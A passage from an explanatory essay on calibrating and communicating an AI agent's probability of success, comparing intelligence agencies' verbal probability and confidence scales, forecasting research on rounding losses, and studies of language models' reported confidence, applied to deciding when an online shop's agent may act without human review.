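None of these scales would suit the online shop from the previous section. Its 98% threshold for refunds falls inside the top level of both national scales. If the refunds that an agent called "almost certain" were spread evenly between 95% and 99%, their average success rate would be 97%, and each would have an expected loss of $6, compared with $4 for a review. The shop would lose money by letting them all run without review. The 99.9% threshold for supplier payouts is above the top of the US scale. Many of an agent's routine actions have a chance of success near 99%, but the agencies designed their scales for questions such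 as whether a country will invade its neighbor, where few honest estimates come close to that.

Analysts may not use the official scale much, even for its intended purpose. In The Cipher Brief's *Intelligence Reform Should Include an Updated Probability Yardstick*, a former US analyst who wrote and edited thousands of assessments estimates that only a tiny percentage used the seven-level framework. The analyst proposes cutting it to four levels, which people find easier to choose among. The estimate is one person's recollection, but it suggests that publishing a scale isn't enough to get people to use it.

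### Confidence in the basis for a judgment

Both countries have a second scale, analytic confidence, which rates how good the basis for a judgment is as low, moderate or high. ODNI's criteria are the logic and evidence behind the judgment, including the quantity and quality of the sources, and the analysts' understanding of the topic. The UK government uses three criteria: the information available, the rigor of the analysis, and how complex and changeable the situation is. British analysts also state where the remaining uncertainty comes from and, where appropriate, what would reduce it.

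An analyst can have high confidence that an event is 50% likely. Suppose a coding agent is about to rerun an automated test that has passed in 500 of its last 1,000 runs, apparently at random. The agent has excellent evidence that the next run has about a 50% chance of passing, so its analytic confidence in that estimate is high. Now suppose the agent is about to call another company's service for the first time, with no documentation. It might also estimate a 50% chance that the call will succeed, but its confidence would be low because one more piece of information could change the estimate a lot.

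An agent that uses "high confidence" the way intelligence agencies do could truthfully report it for an action with an even chance of failing. If the action were a refund, a rule that let high-confidence actions skip review would save a $4 review at an expected loss of $100. The opposite mistake wastes less money. An agent that has seen few refunds of a particular kind could report low confidence in one that is very likely to be right, and a person would then review it.

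Analytic confidence makes no difference to a single decision once the agent's probability estimate accounts for all its doubts. The expected loss from acting alone is (1 − p)L, which is linear in p, so only the average value of p matters. Suppose the shop has two kinds of refund, each with an estimated success rate of 98.5%. The estimate for the first comes from thousands of past cases. The second is new, and its true rate is equally likely to be 99.9% or 97.1%. Each has an expected loss of $3, which is less than the $4 cost of a review, so the agent should issue both without review.

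Analytic confidence does matter when deciding whether to gather more evidence. If the shop learned that the true rate for the new kind was 97.1%, the expected loss would be $5.80 and it would review those refunds, saving $1.80 on each. There is a 50% chance of this, so knowing the true rate is worth an average of $0.90 per refund. Knowing more about the first kind is worth almost nothing. A report of weak evidence is therefore a good reason to sample some outcomes early, even when the action should go ahead.

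The probability and confidence scales are not fully independent. A paper from the National Intelligence University, written in about 2019 and released in 2024, contrasts two invented forecasts. In one, a country "probably" will invade its neighbor and the analysts have moderate confidence in that judgment, which makes sense. In the other, it "almost certainly" will invade and the analysts have low confidence, which the paper calls nonsensical. This can be shown mathematically for the high probabilities of success often required before an agent may act without review. If the agent's overall estimate of success is 98%, the average of all the failure rates it considers possible is 2%. There can then be at most a 10% chance that the true failure rate is 20% or more, because a higher chance would by itself push the average above 2%. An agent with very little evidence can't rule out high failure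 rates that firmly, so it can't honestly report 98%.

### Confusion between the two scales

The directive does not define low, moderate or high confidence. According to the National Intelligence University paper, most US agencies adopted the three levels from the National Intelligence Council, which writes joint assessments, but they disagreed about the criteria for assigning them. All emphasized the quality of the sources. Some also considered the number of assumptions, the difficulty of the question or the chance that an adversary was deceiving them. Analysts appeared to choose "moderate" by default for most products. The paper's options for reform included dropping confidence levels.

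Senior readers also had trouble, especially when a probability and a confidence level appeared in the same sentence. ODNI now forbids that combination. The rule makes readers less likely to merge the two, but it doesn't define "moderate" confidence.

The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which serves the US military, had tried a different format in 1976. *If the Weatherman Can* (Marchio, 2014) describes how its analysts gave the probability of a judgment as a percentage and their confidence in the sources as a letter, with A for high, B for medium and C for low. A label such as "70%, C" therefore kept the two measures separate. The agency then surveyed 750 readers and got 128 replies. A majority liked the percentages, but few were enthusiastic about the letters, so the agency kept the percentages and dropped the letters. The survey didn't test whether readers understood the format, and most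 recipients didn't reply. Still, it suggests that readers who have to make a decision want to know the probability first.

Readers can cite low confidence as a reason to discount a finding. In June 2025, after US aircraft bombed three Iranian nuclear sites, news organizations reported on a leaked DIA assessment that the strikes had set Iran's program back by only a few months. The agency called the assessment preliminary and low-confidence. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth repeated that description when he played down the finding, and President Trump called the intelligence inconclusive while insisting that the strikes had destroyed the sites.

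As the agencies use the term, "low confidence" meant that the evidence was thin, since nobody had yet inspected the sites. That was a good reason to expect revisions, and the next day the CIA director said that newer intelligence pointed to severe damage that would take years to repair. But the label did not mean that "a few months" was probably wrong. It also did not make total destruction more likely, because anyone who claimed that in the first days had the same thin evidence.

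A person reviewing an agent's actions can also confuse probability with confidence. "Low" could mean that the agent expects the action to fail, in which case it should probably try something else. It could also mean that the agent doesn't know whether the action will work, in which case the reviewer should look for the missing information. A log that records only "low" doesn't show which is meant.

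### How readers interpret probability words

Experiments have confirmed that Kent's colleagues were typical. In the 1970s, researchers showed 23 NATO officers sentences that differed only in the probability phrase and asked what percentage each conveyed. The officers broadly agreed about "better than even" but disagreed widely about most of the others. Wark's earlier survey, *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, published alongside Kent's essay, found general agreement on "probable" and some of its equivalents, but much disagreement about other expressions. "Possible" is especially vague. According to the studies reviewed in *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty*, people use and understand it to mean anything from 17% to 89%, with an average of 42%.

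An obvious remedy is to publish a table of definitions. In *Verbal probabilities* (2019), Wintle, Fraser and colleagues tested how well this works on 924 members of the public, more than half of them in Australia. Participants read eight sentences from US intelligence reports that contained "very unlikely", "unlikely", "likely" or "very likely". For each sentence, they gave their lowest, highest and best estimates of the probability they thought the writer meant. One group saw only the words. The others could open the official table through a link, see the range by moving the mouse over the phrase, or read it in brackets in the sentence.

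| Format | Average overlap with the official range | Best estimates inside the official range |
|---|---|---|
| Words only | 32% | 59% |
| Link to the table | 39% | 64% |
| Range shown on mouse-over | 40% | 65% |
| Range in brackets | 66% | 82% |

The link and the mouse-over helped little, partly because only about half of the participants who had them used them. Even among those who did, average overlap was only 44% and 49%, and many had looked up just a few of the eight phrases. Printing the range in the sentence worked much better because readers saw it without having to do anything.

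Even in the best format, 18% of best estimates were outside a range printed in front of the reader. The overlap figures, however, understate how well readers understood the terms. On NATO's scale, for example, "even chance" covers 40% to 60%. A reader who takes it to mean 45% to 55% gets an overlap of only 50%, even though their whole range is within NATO's. In *On measuring agreement with numerically bounded linguistic probability schemes*, David Mandel and Daniel Irwin reanalyzed the data with a measure that doesn't penalize such precision. Agreement was higher in every format, but the advantage of the brackets remained.

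The psychologist David Budescu and colleagues had found a similar pattern with reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). According to Wintle and colleagues, 21% of readers' best estimates fell inside the official range when they saw only words, 19% when they had the table of definitions and 30% when the range was in the sentence. Printing the range also worked better in later studies across 24 countries and 17 languages. The figures may be so low partly because the panel's ranges overlap. It defines "likely" as above 66% and "very likely" as above 90%, so an event with a 95% chance is both, but a reader could suppose that "likely" stops at 90%. In another experiment, people's interpretations of such words were closer to the intended meaning when they saw both ends of the range ("66–100%") than when they saw only the lower end ("above 66%").

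Giving a numerical range may make the probability word unnecessary. Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities*, tested this with 1,202 people in Canada and the United States. Participants studied NATO's scale, then read an invented forecast about 1,000 displaced civilians. The forecast gave the probability in words ("likely"), in words with the range ("likely", 60–90%) or as the range alone. The two formats with numbers did equally well, and both did clearly better than words alone.

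In the words-only group, the median estimates for "likely" and "unlikely" were almost the same, at around 50%. Many participants had answered exactly 50%, perhaps to say that they didn't know, and when the researchers left them out, the medians moved into the official ranges. About one in nine people in this group answered 50% and gave no range around it, compared with 0.3% in the other groups, which suggests that some readers don't translate a probability word into a number at all.

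These experiments used ordinary readers and forecasts about world events, so the exact percentages won't apply to engineers who read an agent's log every day. Regular readers will probably learn the scale over time, but new reviewers, auditors and managers also read the log, and printing the range beside the word takes almost no effort.

The wording of a question can also affect how widely interpretations vary. In Wintle and colleagues' experiment, best estimates for "unlikely" had a standard deviation of about 21 percentage points, compared with 13 for "likely". Mandel had earlier found that people distinguished better between probability words when the words described a success rather than a failure. But Mandel and Irwin found no such effect when they described the same outcome as half the civilians surviving or half dying, so the evidence is mixed. Deciding whether an agent may act without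 review requires the probability of success in any case, so asking for it directly is safer.

People interpret the same word as a higher probability when the outcome is worse. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* describes a study in which people took "possible" to mean a higher chance of deafness than of insomnia, although the two conditions were equally common. A reviewer could similarly think a "possible error" is more likely in a $4,000 payout than in a $40 credit. That would count the stakes twice, because the shop has already used them to set a stricter threshold for payouts.

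### Why the agencies keep words

Britain's official reason for using words is that percentages would make judgments look too precise, since most judgments do not come from quantitative data. Officials and scholars have also worried that decision makers would mistake a number for a scientific measurement, and that many people find numerical reasoning unnatural and would make more mistakes with it. The DIA once printed percentages in its reports, but by 2015 it was telling its analysts not to use them to express likelihood.

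Colleagues whom Kent called "poets" made a more literary version of this argument. They believed that a writer on political affairs could convey only a general sense of the odds, and that a fixed vocabulary would lose the flavor of expressions such as "may well". Kent disagreed, but admitted that their best point was about readers, many of whom are poets too and will miss a precise meaning however carefully the writer puts it. The words-only experiments seem to prove this point, although readers did much better when they saw numbers.

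A range such as "60–90%" answers the objection about false precision because it doesn't imply that the analyst knows the probability to the nearest point, and it is much clearer than "likely". From 2004 to 2011, a Canadian intelligence unit printed odds out of ten beside its probability words. Wintle and colleagues report that staff at first worried that the numbers would look scientific, but became used to them. The unit's head thought that analysts' judgments received more attention as a result, though this is the impression of the person who introduced the system, not the result of a controlled test. Researchers have separately tested how rounding probabilities into words affects accuracy, using a large forecasting tournament.

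Vague words can also be convenient for the person who chooses them. Someone who knows that the true probability is 57% but wants the audience to believe it is higher can say "probable" without lying, whereas "66%" would be false. In two experiments, Thaler, Toma and Wang (2024, *Numbers Tell, Words Sell*) found that people do use words this way to persuade others. Vague words are harder to check afterwards too, because no result can show that an undefined "fair chance" was wrong.

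Words can also carry advice. *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers* (Collins and Mandel, 2019) reports an experiment in which verbal probabilities conveyed an implied recommendation more clearly than they conveyed a probability, while numbers did the opposite. This is a problem for intelligence agencies, whose analysts are supposed to leave policy to others. It is also a problem for a gate on an AI agent's actions, because a reviewer who reads "high confidence" may take it as a suggestion to approve when the operator wanted an independent check.

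The case for using words instead of numbers is weaker for agents than for analysts, because software can compare 97% with 98% without treating either figure as more reliable just because it is precise. The other advantages of words come from having a short scale, and they remain when each word is defined.

### A definition of low, medium and high for an agent

The shop could start by defining success as a refund that the customer was owed, that was for the correct amount, and that nobody had to reverse within 30 days. The agent then reports the probability that each refund will meet that definition. If the boundaries between low, medium and high confidence are set at 90% and 98%, the shop can use the same scale for goodwill credits, refunds and supplier payouts.

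| Report, as printed in the log | Meaning | Credits | Refunds | Payouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| high (98–100%) | The probability of success is 98% or more. | run | run | review |
| medium (90–98%) | It is at least 90% but below 98%. | run | review | review |
| low (0–90%) | It is below 90%. | review | review | review |
| no estimate | The agent has no basis for choosing a level. | review | review | review |

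Credits and payouts need their own definitions of success, but the percentage range for each confidence level stays the same. A value on the boundary between two levels counts as the higher one, so exactly 98% is "high". A person reviews every payout because the threshold for payouts is 99.9% and "high" starts at 98%.

The instructions should state that each action reported as "high" must have at least a 98% chance of success. A 98% average across a category is not enough, because it can hide a lower chance of success for disputed refunds among routine ones.

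"No estimate" means that the agent can't judge, which is how Kent wanted analysts to use "possible". Military attachés had a similar option. They graded reports from 1 (confirmed) to 5 (probably false), and used 6 when nobody could judge. Without this option, an agent that lacks the necessary information has to pick a level anyway, and it might choose "medium" for the same reason that analysts seem to default to "moderate". The gate treats "no estimate" like "low", but the operator should count the two separately. Many "no estimate" reports may mean that the agent lacks access to the order history, which is easier to fix than poor judgment.

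The quality of the evidence goes in a separate field, in plain words and without the word "confidence". An entry might read "high (98–100%); order and payment records match; 1,200 similar refunds on file" or "medium (90–98%); customer's account only, no delivery record". The gate does not use this field, but it can help a reviewer decide what to check first and help the operator choose which unreviewed actions to sample.

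A definition like this gives the agent and the people around it the same scale, but it can't make the agent's estimates accurate. The meaning of "high" can also change with the threshold. If the cost of a wrong refund doubles to $400, the minimum probability for "high" rises from 98% to 99%, so the word means something different in last month's log. Printing the range beside the word in every report keeps old entries readable and helps keep people from counting "high" actions from before and after the change together.

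## How much accuracy is lost by rounding probabilities into words

If a gate records only the word "high", the difference between 98% and 99.9% is lost, even when the word is precisely defined. That matters only if the estimator could tell the two probabilities apart. Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018) tested this in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, using 888,328 forecasts about world politics. They rounded each forecast to a level on a verbal scale and measured how much worse it scored. With three levels, scores were 12% worse on average for all forecasters and 236% worse for the best ones, though the 236% figure exaggerates the typical loss.

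### The Brier score

The researchers used the Brier score, which is the squared gap between a forecast and the outcome. Suppose a forecaster gives a 60% chance that Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, will lose office by the end of 2018. If he does, the score is (1 − 0.6)² = 0.16. If he stays, the score is (0 − 0.6)² = 0.36. Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25 either way.

If the true probability is p and the forecaster reports q, the expected score is

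p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (p − q)²

A forecast's expected score is the sum of uncertainty that no forecaster can remove and a penalty for reporting the wrong number. Rounding affects only the penalty. Take a three-level scale whose top level runs from 67% to 100%, with a midpoint of 83.3%. Rounding to that midpoint adds 0.018 to the expected score of a correct 70% forecast, which was 0.21 before rounding, and makes it 8% worse. It adds 0.022 to the expected score of a correct 98% forecast, which was only 0.0196, and makes it 110% worse. Rounding therefore does the most harm, proportionally, to forecasters who can often justify a number near 0% or 100%.

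### Four verbal scales

The forecasts came from the Good Judgment Project, a research team that competed in tournaments run by a US intelligence research agency from 2011 to 2015. Its 1,832 volunteers answered 380 yes-or-no questions, such as whether North Korea would detonate a nuclear bomb by a certain date. They gave percentages, and the researchers later replaced each percentage with the midpoint of its bin, choosing a side at random when a forecast fell on an edge. They tried four sets of bins:

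- two bins, for phrases such as "we judge", which imply only that a statement is probably true
- three equal bins, for low, moderate and high confidence
- seven equal bins, from older US intelligence guidelines
- the seven unequal bins of Directive 203, the current US standard

The three-bin version treats confidence as a probability, although the official definitions do not. Friedman and colleagues knew this but argued that analysts often confuse the two. They cite the 2017 US assessment of Russian interference in the presidential election, whose key judgments used "high confidence" and "moderate confidence" but none of the probability terms in the report's own guide. Treating confidence as a probability is still correct for a test in which an agent is asked how likely an action is to succeed.

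For each question, the researchers calculated the percentage change in a group's average score. A rise from 0.160 to 0.200, for example, counts as a 25% loss. The table shows the mean loss across questions, with the median in brackets.

| Forecasters | Two bins | Three bins | Seven equal bins | Directive 203 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 31.4% (22.1%) | 11.8% (7.3%) | 1.9% (1.2%) | 0.7% (0.9%) |
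| Untrained, working alone | 15.0% (9.9%) | 5.9% (3.6%) | 0.5% (0.2%) | 0.5% (0.6%) |
| Trained, working in teams | 48.6% (30.1%) | 17.8% (11.0%) | 3.3% (2.4%) | 0.8% (0.9%) |
| Superforecasters | 562.0% (141.7%) | 236.1% (54.7%) | 40.4% (10.2%) | 6.1% (1.7%) |

Superforecasters were the top 2% of each year's participants, and they generally stayed ahead in later years. Their mean loss of 236% is so high because they were almost perfect on some questions. A forecaster who gives a 1% chance to something that doesn't happen scores 0.0001. Rounding the forecast to 16.7% raises the score to 0.028, which is 278 times as high but still good. Their median loss of 55% better reflects the loss on a typical question, and is more than seven times the median for all forecasters.

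Some of the loss comes from rounding to the midpoint of each bin rather than from having only three bins. Suppose half the forecasts in the top third are 90%, half are 98%, and the events happen at those rates. Rounding them all to the midpoint, 83.3%, makes the Brier score 24% worse, while rounding them to their average, 94%, makes it only 3% worse. Friedman and colleagues also tried replacing forecasts with the average for their bin, and their findings held. *The Value of Precision in Geopolitical Forecasting* (2015), an earlier draft of the study with fewer forecasts, reports that this reduced the losses for most groups but did not eliminate them. Someone who uses confidence labels to decide when an agent can act without review can also record outcomes and use them to correct the probability assigned to each label. The three-bin figures therefore probably overstate how much accuracy would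 be lost with three labels corrected this way.

### Where the losses were largest

Rounding superforecasters' probabilities into seven equal bins reduced accuracy most at the two ends of the scale. Scores for forecasts below about 14% or above about 86% became 86% worse on average, compared with 16% worse in the neighboring bins and 2% worse around the middle.

Across all forecasters, the largest average loss was 4.3%, in the bins next to the end bins. In the end bins, rounding slightly improved the score on the median question, probably because forecasters were overconfident. If someone reports 99% when the true probability is 90%, the penalty is 0.0081, and rounding to the top bin's midpoint of 92.9% reduces it to 0.0008. A coarse scale can therefore help an overconfident forecaster, although correcting the numbers directly would also work and would keep the detail.

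Losses also depended on how far ahead people were forecasting. The published article reports that its findings were generally consistent across time horizons, but the presence of a loss was more consistent than its size. In the draft, the average loss from rounding to three bins was 29% for forecasts made less than 29 days before a question closed, and 6% for those made more than 83 days before. For superforecasters, the long-range loss was still 61%. These figures exclude the easiest forecasts, those of 5% or less in the last two weeks. Excluding them reduced the overall three-bin loss in the draft from 10.8% to 7.6%.

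Friedman and colleagues sorted the questions into 11 regions and 15 topics and found that neither helped much to predict how many levels forecasters could use. Difficulty mattered more. In the draft, two signs of difficulty (how much people's estimates varied and how far the average was from 50%) together explained 61% of the variation between questions.

After the researchers accounted for accuracy, forecasters benefited more from precision if the project had randomly assigned them to an hour of probability training or to work in teams. Those with more education or better numerical skills didn't benefit more.

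### How numbers affect decisions and estimates

*Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser, 2017) tested a fear that the tournament didn't, that numbers make weak evidence look scientific. Its participants were 407 national security officials, most of them US military officers at about the rank of colonel, and 3,017 people recruited online.

In the first experiment, participants read about a proposed hostage rescue, a drone strike or aid to local forces fighting insurgents. Some saw the chances in words and others in percentages. In one version of the rescue, for instance, the hostages were "likely" or 65% likely to be at the suspected site. Participants then used seven-point scales to rate their support for acting and for waiting for more information.

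Numbers did not make people readier to act, more responsive to good and bad odds, or less willing to wait, as would be expected if numbers create an illusion of rigor. Online participants who saw numbers supported action 0.45 points less on average than those who saw words. Among 208 officials who read all three scenarios, the difference was 0.10 points and could easily have been chance. But among 199 others who read only the rescue scenario, support for acting fell from 5.33 with words to 4.52 with numbers, and support for waiting rose from 3.14 to 4.11.

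This finding mildly supports showing reviewers a percentage beside an agent's proposed action. It doesn't show that the more cautious decisions were better, because the scenarios were fictional and had no right answer.

The second experiment supported a different concern, that people estimate less accurately when they use numbers. Participants judged the chances that 35 statements about world affairs were true, using either percentages or seven words. Most of the statements had known answers, such as whether Russia's economy grew in 2014. To compare the groups fairly, the researchers converted both kinds of answer to the same seven values. Officials who used numbers had Brier scores 14% worse than those who used words, and for online participants the gap was 11%. Other ways of converting the words reduced these gaps to as little as 6% and 4%, but didn't remove them.

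People who used numbers gave more extreme answers. Officials' estimates were on average 26 percentage points away from 50% when they used numbers and 19 when they used words. This may be because someone who wants to leave room for doubt starts at 100% and comes down to 90% or 95%, whereas "very likely" covers probabilities as low as 80%.

The weakest estimators caused most of the gap. In the more accurate half of each sample, numbers and words were about equally accurate. Friedman and colleagues suggested that training might correct the problem. *The World is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025) later reported that two minutes of training significantly improved performance in a study of 1,894 national security officials.

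The tournament and the second experiment are consistent, because rounding removes detail from a number someone has already chosen, while asking for a word may lead them to make a different judgment. Friedman, Baker and colleagues acknowledge that they did not assign forecasters to different scales, so their results don't directly compare people who answer in words with people who answer in numbers.

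### What a rounding test can miss

The tournament study, *The Value of Precision in Geopolitical Forecasting*, also estimated how many probability levels forecasters could use. The researchers rounded forecasts into two bins, then three, and so on, until the loss of accuracy was no longer statistically significant. Superforecasters averaged 11.3 levels, while the average for all individuals was 3.8. The lower figure might suggest that low, medium and high are nearly enough for most people.

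A test on one person's forecasts can easily miss a real loss of accuracy, so failing to detect one doesn't show that rounding is harmless. Suppose a forecaster's probabilities are exactly right and have an average expected Brier score of 0.15. Rounding them to the nearest 10 percentage points raises the score by about 0.0008, or roughly 0.6%. But the change on a single forecast varies by chance with a standard deviation of about 0.022, some 27 times the average loss. A simple one-sided test at the 5% level would need about 4,500 independent forecasts to have an 80% chance of detecting the loss. The average person in the draft answered 93 questions, which would give the test about a 10% chance of detecting it.

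Friedman and colleagues chose a cautious test because they wanted to show that extra precision holds information. Their counts are therefore better read as minimums. They also found that people who answered more questions appeared to use more levels, but couldn't tell how much of this came from experience and how much from larger samples.

We also have no reason to think that people have a fixed number of confidence levels in their heads. A forecaster torn between 10% and 15% might say 12%. Even if they can't reliably tell 12% from 13%, 12% conveys more information about their estimate than either round number would.

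*Precision of Sets of Forecasts*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, rejects rounding tests because the score for a small set of forecasts can rise and fall as the rounding gets coarser, and because rounding improves forecasts that are worse than random. It proposes adding random noise to the forecasts instead and seeing how much it takes to worsen the score. The score then declines more smoothly, but the tester still has to decide how large a decline counts, and the essay questions whether any fixed cutoff is right. Adding noise also doesn't make up for having too few outcomes.

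### Bins near certainty

The same change in probability can reflect very different amounts of evidence. If p is the probability of success, the odds are p/(1 − p), and the log-odds are the logarithm of that ratio. In base 2, the unit is the bit, and each added bit doubles the odds. Going from 50% to 53.9% adds about 0.23 bits. Going from 96% to 99.9%, also a rise of 3.9 percentage points, adds 5.4 bits because the odds rise from 24:1 to 999:1.

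All four sets of bins put both 96% and 99.9% in the top bin. Yet an agent fails 40 times in 1,000 actions at 96% and only once at 99.9%.

Suppose half of an agent's actions have a 96% chance of success, the other half have a 99.9% chance, and one word covers both. Even if the operator knows that the word means 97.95% on average, the Brier score is 2% worse than it would be with the separate probabilities. The logarithmic score, which penalizes errors in probabilities near 0% or 100% more heavily, is 14% worse.

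As with the shop's refunds, the financial loss from rounding depends on the threshold. At a threshold of 99% with perfect reviewers, an agent using exact probabilities would send only the 96% actions to a person. If one word covers both kinds of action, the best option is to review everything, which costs 82% more. At a threshold of 90%, both kinds run without review, so rounding adds no cost.

The tournament study can't show whether people can tell 99% from 99.9%. The Brier score barely changes between the two. The logarithmic score changes more, but it gives an infinite penalty to a wrong forecast of 0% or 100%, and 19% of the forecasts were at one of those values. Friedman and colleagues changed those forecasts to 1% and 99% before calculating the logarithmic score, which was reasonable for their purpose but erased any difference between forecasts of 99% and 100%.

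### What carries over to agents

How much accuracy rounding loses depends on how much information the numbers contain. If an agent reports 95% for every action, recording "high" instead loses nothing. In the forecasting tournament, rounding to the same three bins raised the error of untrained forecasters working alone by 6% and that of superforecasters by 236%, so the loss for an agent has to be measured on the agent itself. Language models tend to repeat a few round numbers, but rounding their reports could still lose accuracy. About three quarters of the tournament forecasts were multiples of five, and coarser rounding still made them worse.

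Directive 203 and the older scale both have seven levels, but rounding lost an average of 0.7% of accuracy with Directive 203 and 1.9% with the older scale, mainly because Directive 203 has narrower bins near 0% and 100%. This finding about where the bin edges fall applies to AI agents better than the percentages do. If nearly all of an agent's routine actions succeed, three equal bins would put almost all of them into "high".

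An operator with a record of numeric probabilities and outcomes can measure the loss directly by rounding the probabilities into the proposed levels, applying the gate to both versions, and comparing the total cost of failures and reviews. Average Brier loss is a poor substitute for this comparison. Pooling two kinds of refund worsened the shop's Brier score by 0.3% but raised its costs by 24%.

The operator has to ask the agent for a confidence word as well as a probability to learn which word it would have chosen itself, preferably in separate runs on the same proposed actions so that one answer doesn't influence the other.

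## What language models report in words and in numbers

A confidence score from 0 to 100 gives more detail than low, medium or high only if the model uses the extra values, and language models mostly don't. In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) asked six models 3,136 questions about general knowledge, grade-school math and common misconceptions. Each model answered and then gave its confidence as a whole number from 0 to 100. For every model, three values made up 78% to 92% of the scores. The models used only 15 to 28 of the 101 available values.

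| Model | Most common value | Share of reports with that value | Answers correct at that value |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 95 | 42.1% | 85% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100 | 68.4% | 79% |
| Qwen3-235B | 95 | 51.2% | 83% |
| Qwen3-30B | 100 | 55.8% | 71% |
| LLaMA-4-Maverick | 90 | 35.6% | 79% |
| LLaMA-4-Scout | 90 | 38.9% | 76% |

GPT-5.2 reported exactly 95 so often that it matters a great deal whether a rule lets an agent act without review at "at least 95" or only "above 95". If the shop's refund agent reported confidence in the same way, switching from "at least 95" to "above 95" would send 4,210 more of its 10,000 monthly refunds to a person, at a cost of $16,840. The extra review is worth that cost if refunds reported at 95 succeed 85% of the time, as GPT-5.2's answers did, but not if they succeed 99% of the time.

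The reported share of correct answers may be too low. Dai and Wang report that GPT-5.2 solved 78% of the grade-school math problems and Gemini 3.1 Pro 75%, although much older models solve over 90% of the same set. The grading probably marked some right answers wrong, which would make the models look more overconfident than they are. Grading errors can't explain the clustering, which doesn't depend on how answers were graded.

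Of the confidence levels GPT-5.2 reported, 94% were multiples of five. Dai and Wang attribute this to how common round numbers are in the text that models learn from. A shop with a threshold of 98% would therefore get nearly the same results in practice with a threshold of 100%.

Clustering also leaves gaps where an operator may want to put a threshold. Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé, in *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, had Qwen3-32B judge whether film reviews were positive or negative. The model used eight different confidence values, and more than half of its reports were exactly 95%. Rejecting the least confident 23.6% of its judgments gave 97.9% accuracy on the rest. The next available threshold rejected 39.7% and gave 98.7%. An operator who needed 98% would have had to reject 39.7% of the judgments, because there was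 no threshold in between.

Merdjanovska and colleagues' remedy uses the probabilities that the model assigns to each possible digit. Suppose a model writes "95", but had given the first digit a 70% chance of being 9 and a 30% chance of being 8, and was certain of the 5. The average first digit is 8.7, so the score becomes 10 × 8.7 + 5 = 92. With these scores, the operator could reach 98% accuracy by rejecting 28.1% of the judgments. The method needs no extra model calls, but many commercial services don't provide the probabilities. In principle, an operator could also record the probability of the word "high" to help split up a wide "high" category, but the researchers tested only numbers.

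Researchers first studied whether language models could express their confidence usefully. In 2022, Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans trained a model to express its uncertainty in words, and in 2023 Katherine Tian and colleagues compared ways of asking chat models for their confidence. Most later researchers took the 0–100 scale for granted.

### The effect of the numeric scale

Dai and Wang also varied the scale and compared the results using meta-d′, a measure from psychology of how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. The tester picks a cutoff for high confidence, then finds the share of right answers and the share of wrong answers above it. The tester converts each share to a position on a bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle, and subtracts the position for wrong answers from the position for right answers to get meta-d′. If 90% of right answers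 and 50% of wrong ones get high confidence, meta-d′ is 1.28 − 0 = 1.28. If both shares are 90%, it is 0, because high confidence then doesn't help identify the right answers.

| | 0–5 | 0–10 | 0–20 | 0–50 | 0–100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 1.68 | 1.75 | 1.92 | 1.80 | 1.84 |
| Average of seven models | 1.34 | 1.45 | 1.59 | 1.49 | 1.51 |

The average includes Llama-3-8B, an older model that Dai and Wang added for this comparison. The 0–20 scale gave the best result for all seven models and the 0–5 scale the worst. When Dai and Wang retested two models with more random output, the 0–20 scale still gave better results than the 0–100 scale.

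Three words are coarser than the 0–5 scale, but they would not necessarily perform worse. All these scales were numeric, and the prompt explained only their two ends, as "no confidence at all" and "absolute certainty". Dai and Wang also counted confidence as high only if it was above 90% or 95% of the scale. On the 0–5 scale, only a 5 qualified, so any answer rated below "absolute certainty" was counted with the doubtful ones. Part of the poor result for 0–5 may therefore come from where the cut fell. An operator who defines three words can set the boundary to suit the consequences of a wrong decision.

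The 0–20 scale is too coarse for a strict gate. Each step is worth five percentage points, so 19 stands for 95% and 20 for certainty, and no value matches the shop's 98% threshold. The scale may still rank refunds better than a 0–100 scale does.

Asking for a number between 60 and 100, where 60 means no confidence, doesn't give finer reports near the top either. The models' answers crowded even closer to 100, and GPT-5.2's meta-d′ fell from 1.84 to 1.38. Raising the bottom of the scale only to 20 made little difference. Unusual ranges caused errors. 9% of GPT-5.2's reports and 21% of Qwen3-30B's were well outside a scale that ran from 3 to 38.

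Clustering also makes ECE less reliable, because moving the edge of a bin can move a large share of the reports into a different bin. For GPT-5.2 on the general-knowledge questions, the ECE was 0.082 with ten equal-width bins, 0.102 with twenty, and 0.051 with ten bins that each held the same number of reports. When a model uses only about 20 values, an operator can avoid most of this problem by giving each common value its own bin.

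### Labels and numbers for the same answers

The closest comparison of words with numbers comes from *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026). Four models answered multiple-choice questions without reasoning at length first. In separate calls, each model then saw the question and its own answer and rated its confidence, once with a number from 0 to 100 and once with one of ten labels, from "No chance" to "Almost certain". The prompt gave the probability range for each label, such as 0.9–1.0 for "Almost certain". The table shows the AUROC for each format.

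| Model | Factual questions, labels | Factual questions, numbers | Science questions, labels | Science questions, numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.560 | 0.555 | 0.597 | 0.507 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.533 | 0.507 | 0.637 | 0.502 |
| GPT-4o | 0.587 | 0.606 | 0.615 | 0.552 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 0.557 | 0.629 | 0.645 | 0.675 |

Labels did better than numbers in five of the eight comparisons, but both formats did badly. The best AUROC was 0.675, and several were barely above the 0.5 that guessing would give. The probability each model assigned to its chosen option did better in every case, with AUROCs from 0.62 to 0.80. For these models, changing the format would have helped much less than finding a better signal.

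The two formats also ranked the answers differently. The rank correlation between labels and numbers, which is 1 if both put the answers in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated, ranged from 0.03 to 0.51. Some of the low values arose because the numbers hardly varied. On the science questions, almost 99% of Gemma 4's numbers were 100. But even 0.51 is far below what rounding the numbers into labels would produce. The labels are evidently not just coarser versions of the numbers, so Blackwell's result that a coarser report can't be worth more doesn't settle which format to use.

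Giving the ranges in the prompt did not make the labels accurate. GPT-4o's labels still had an ECE of 0.41 on the science questions.

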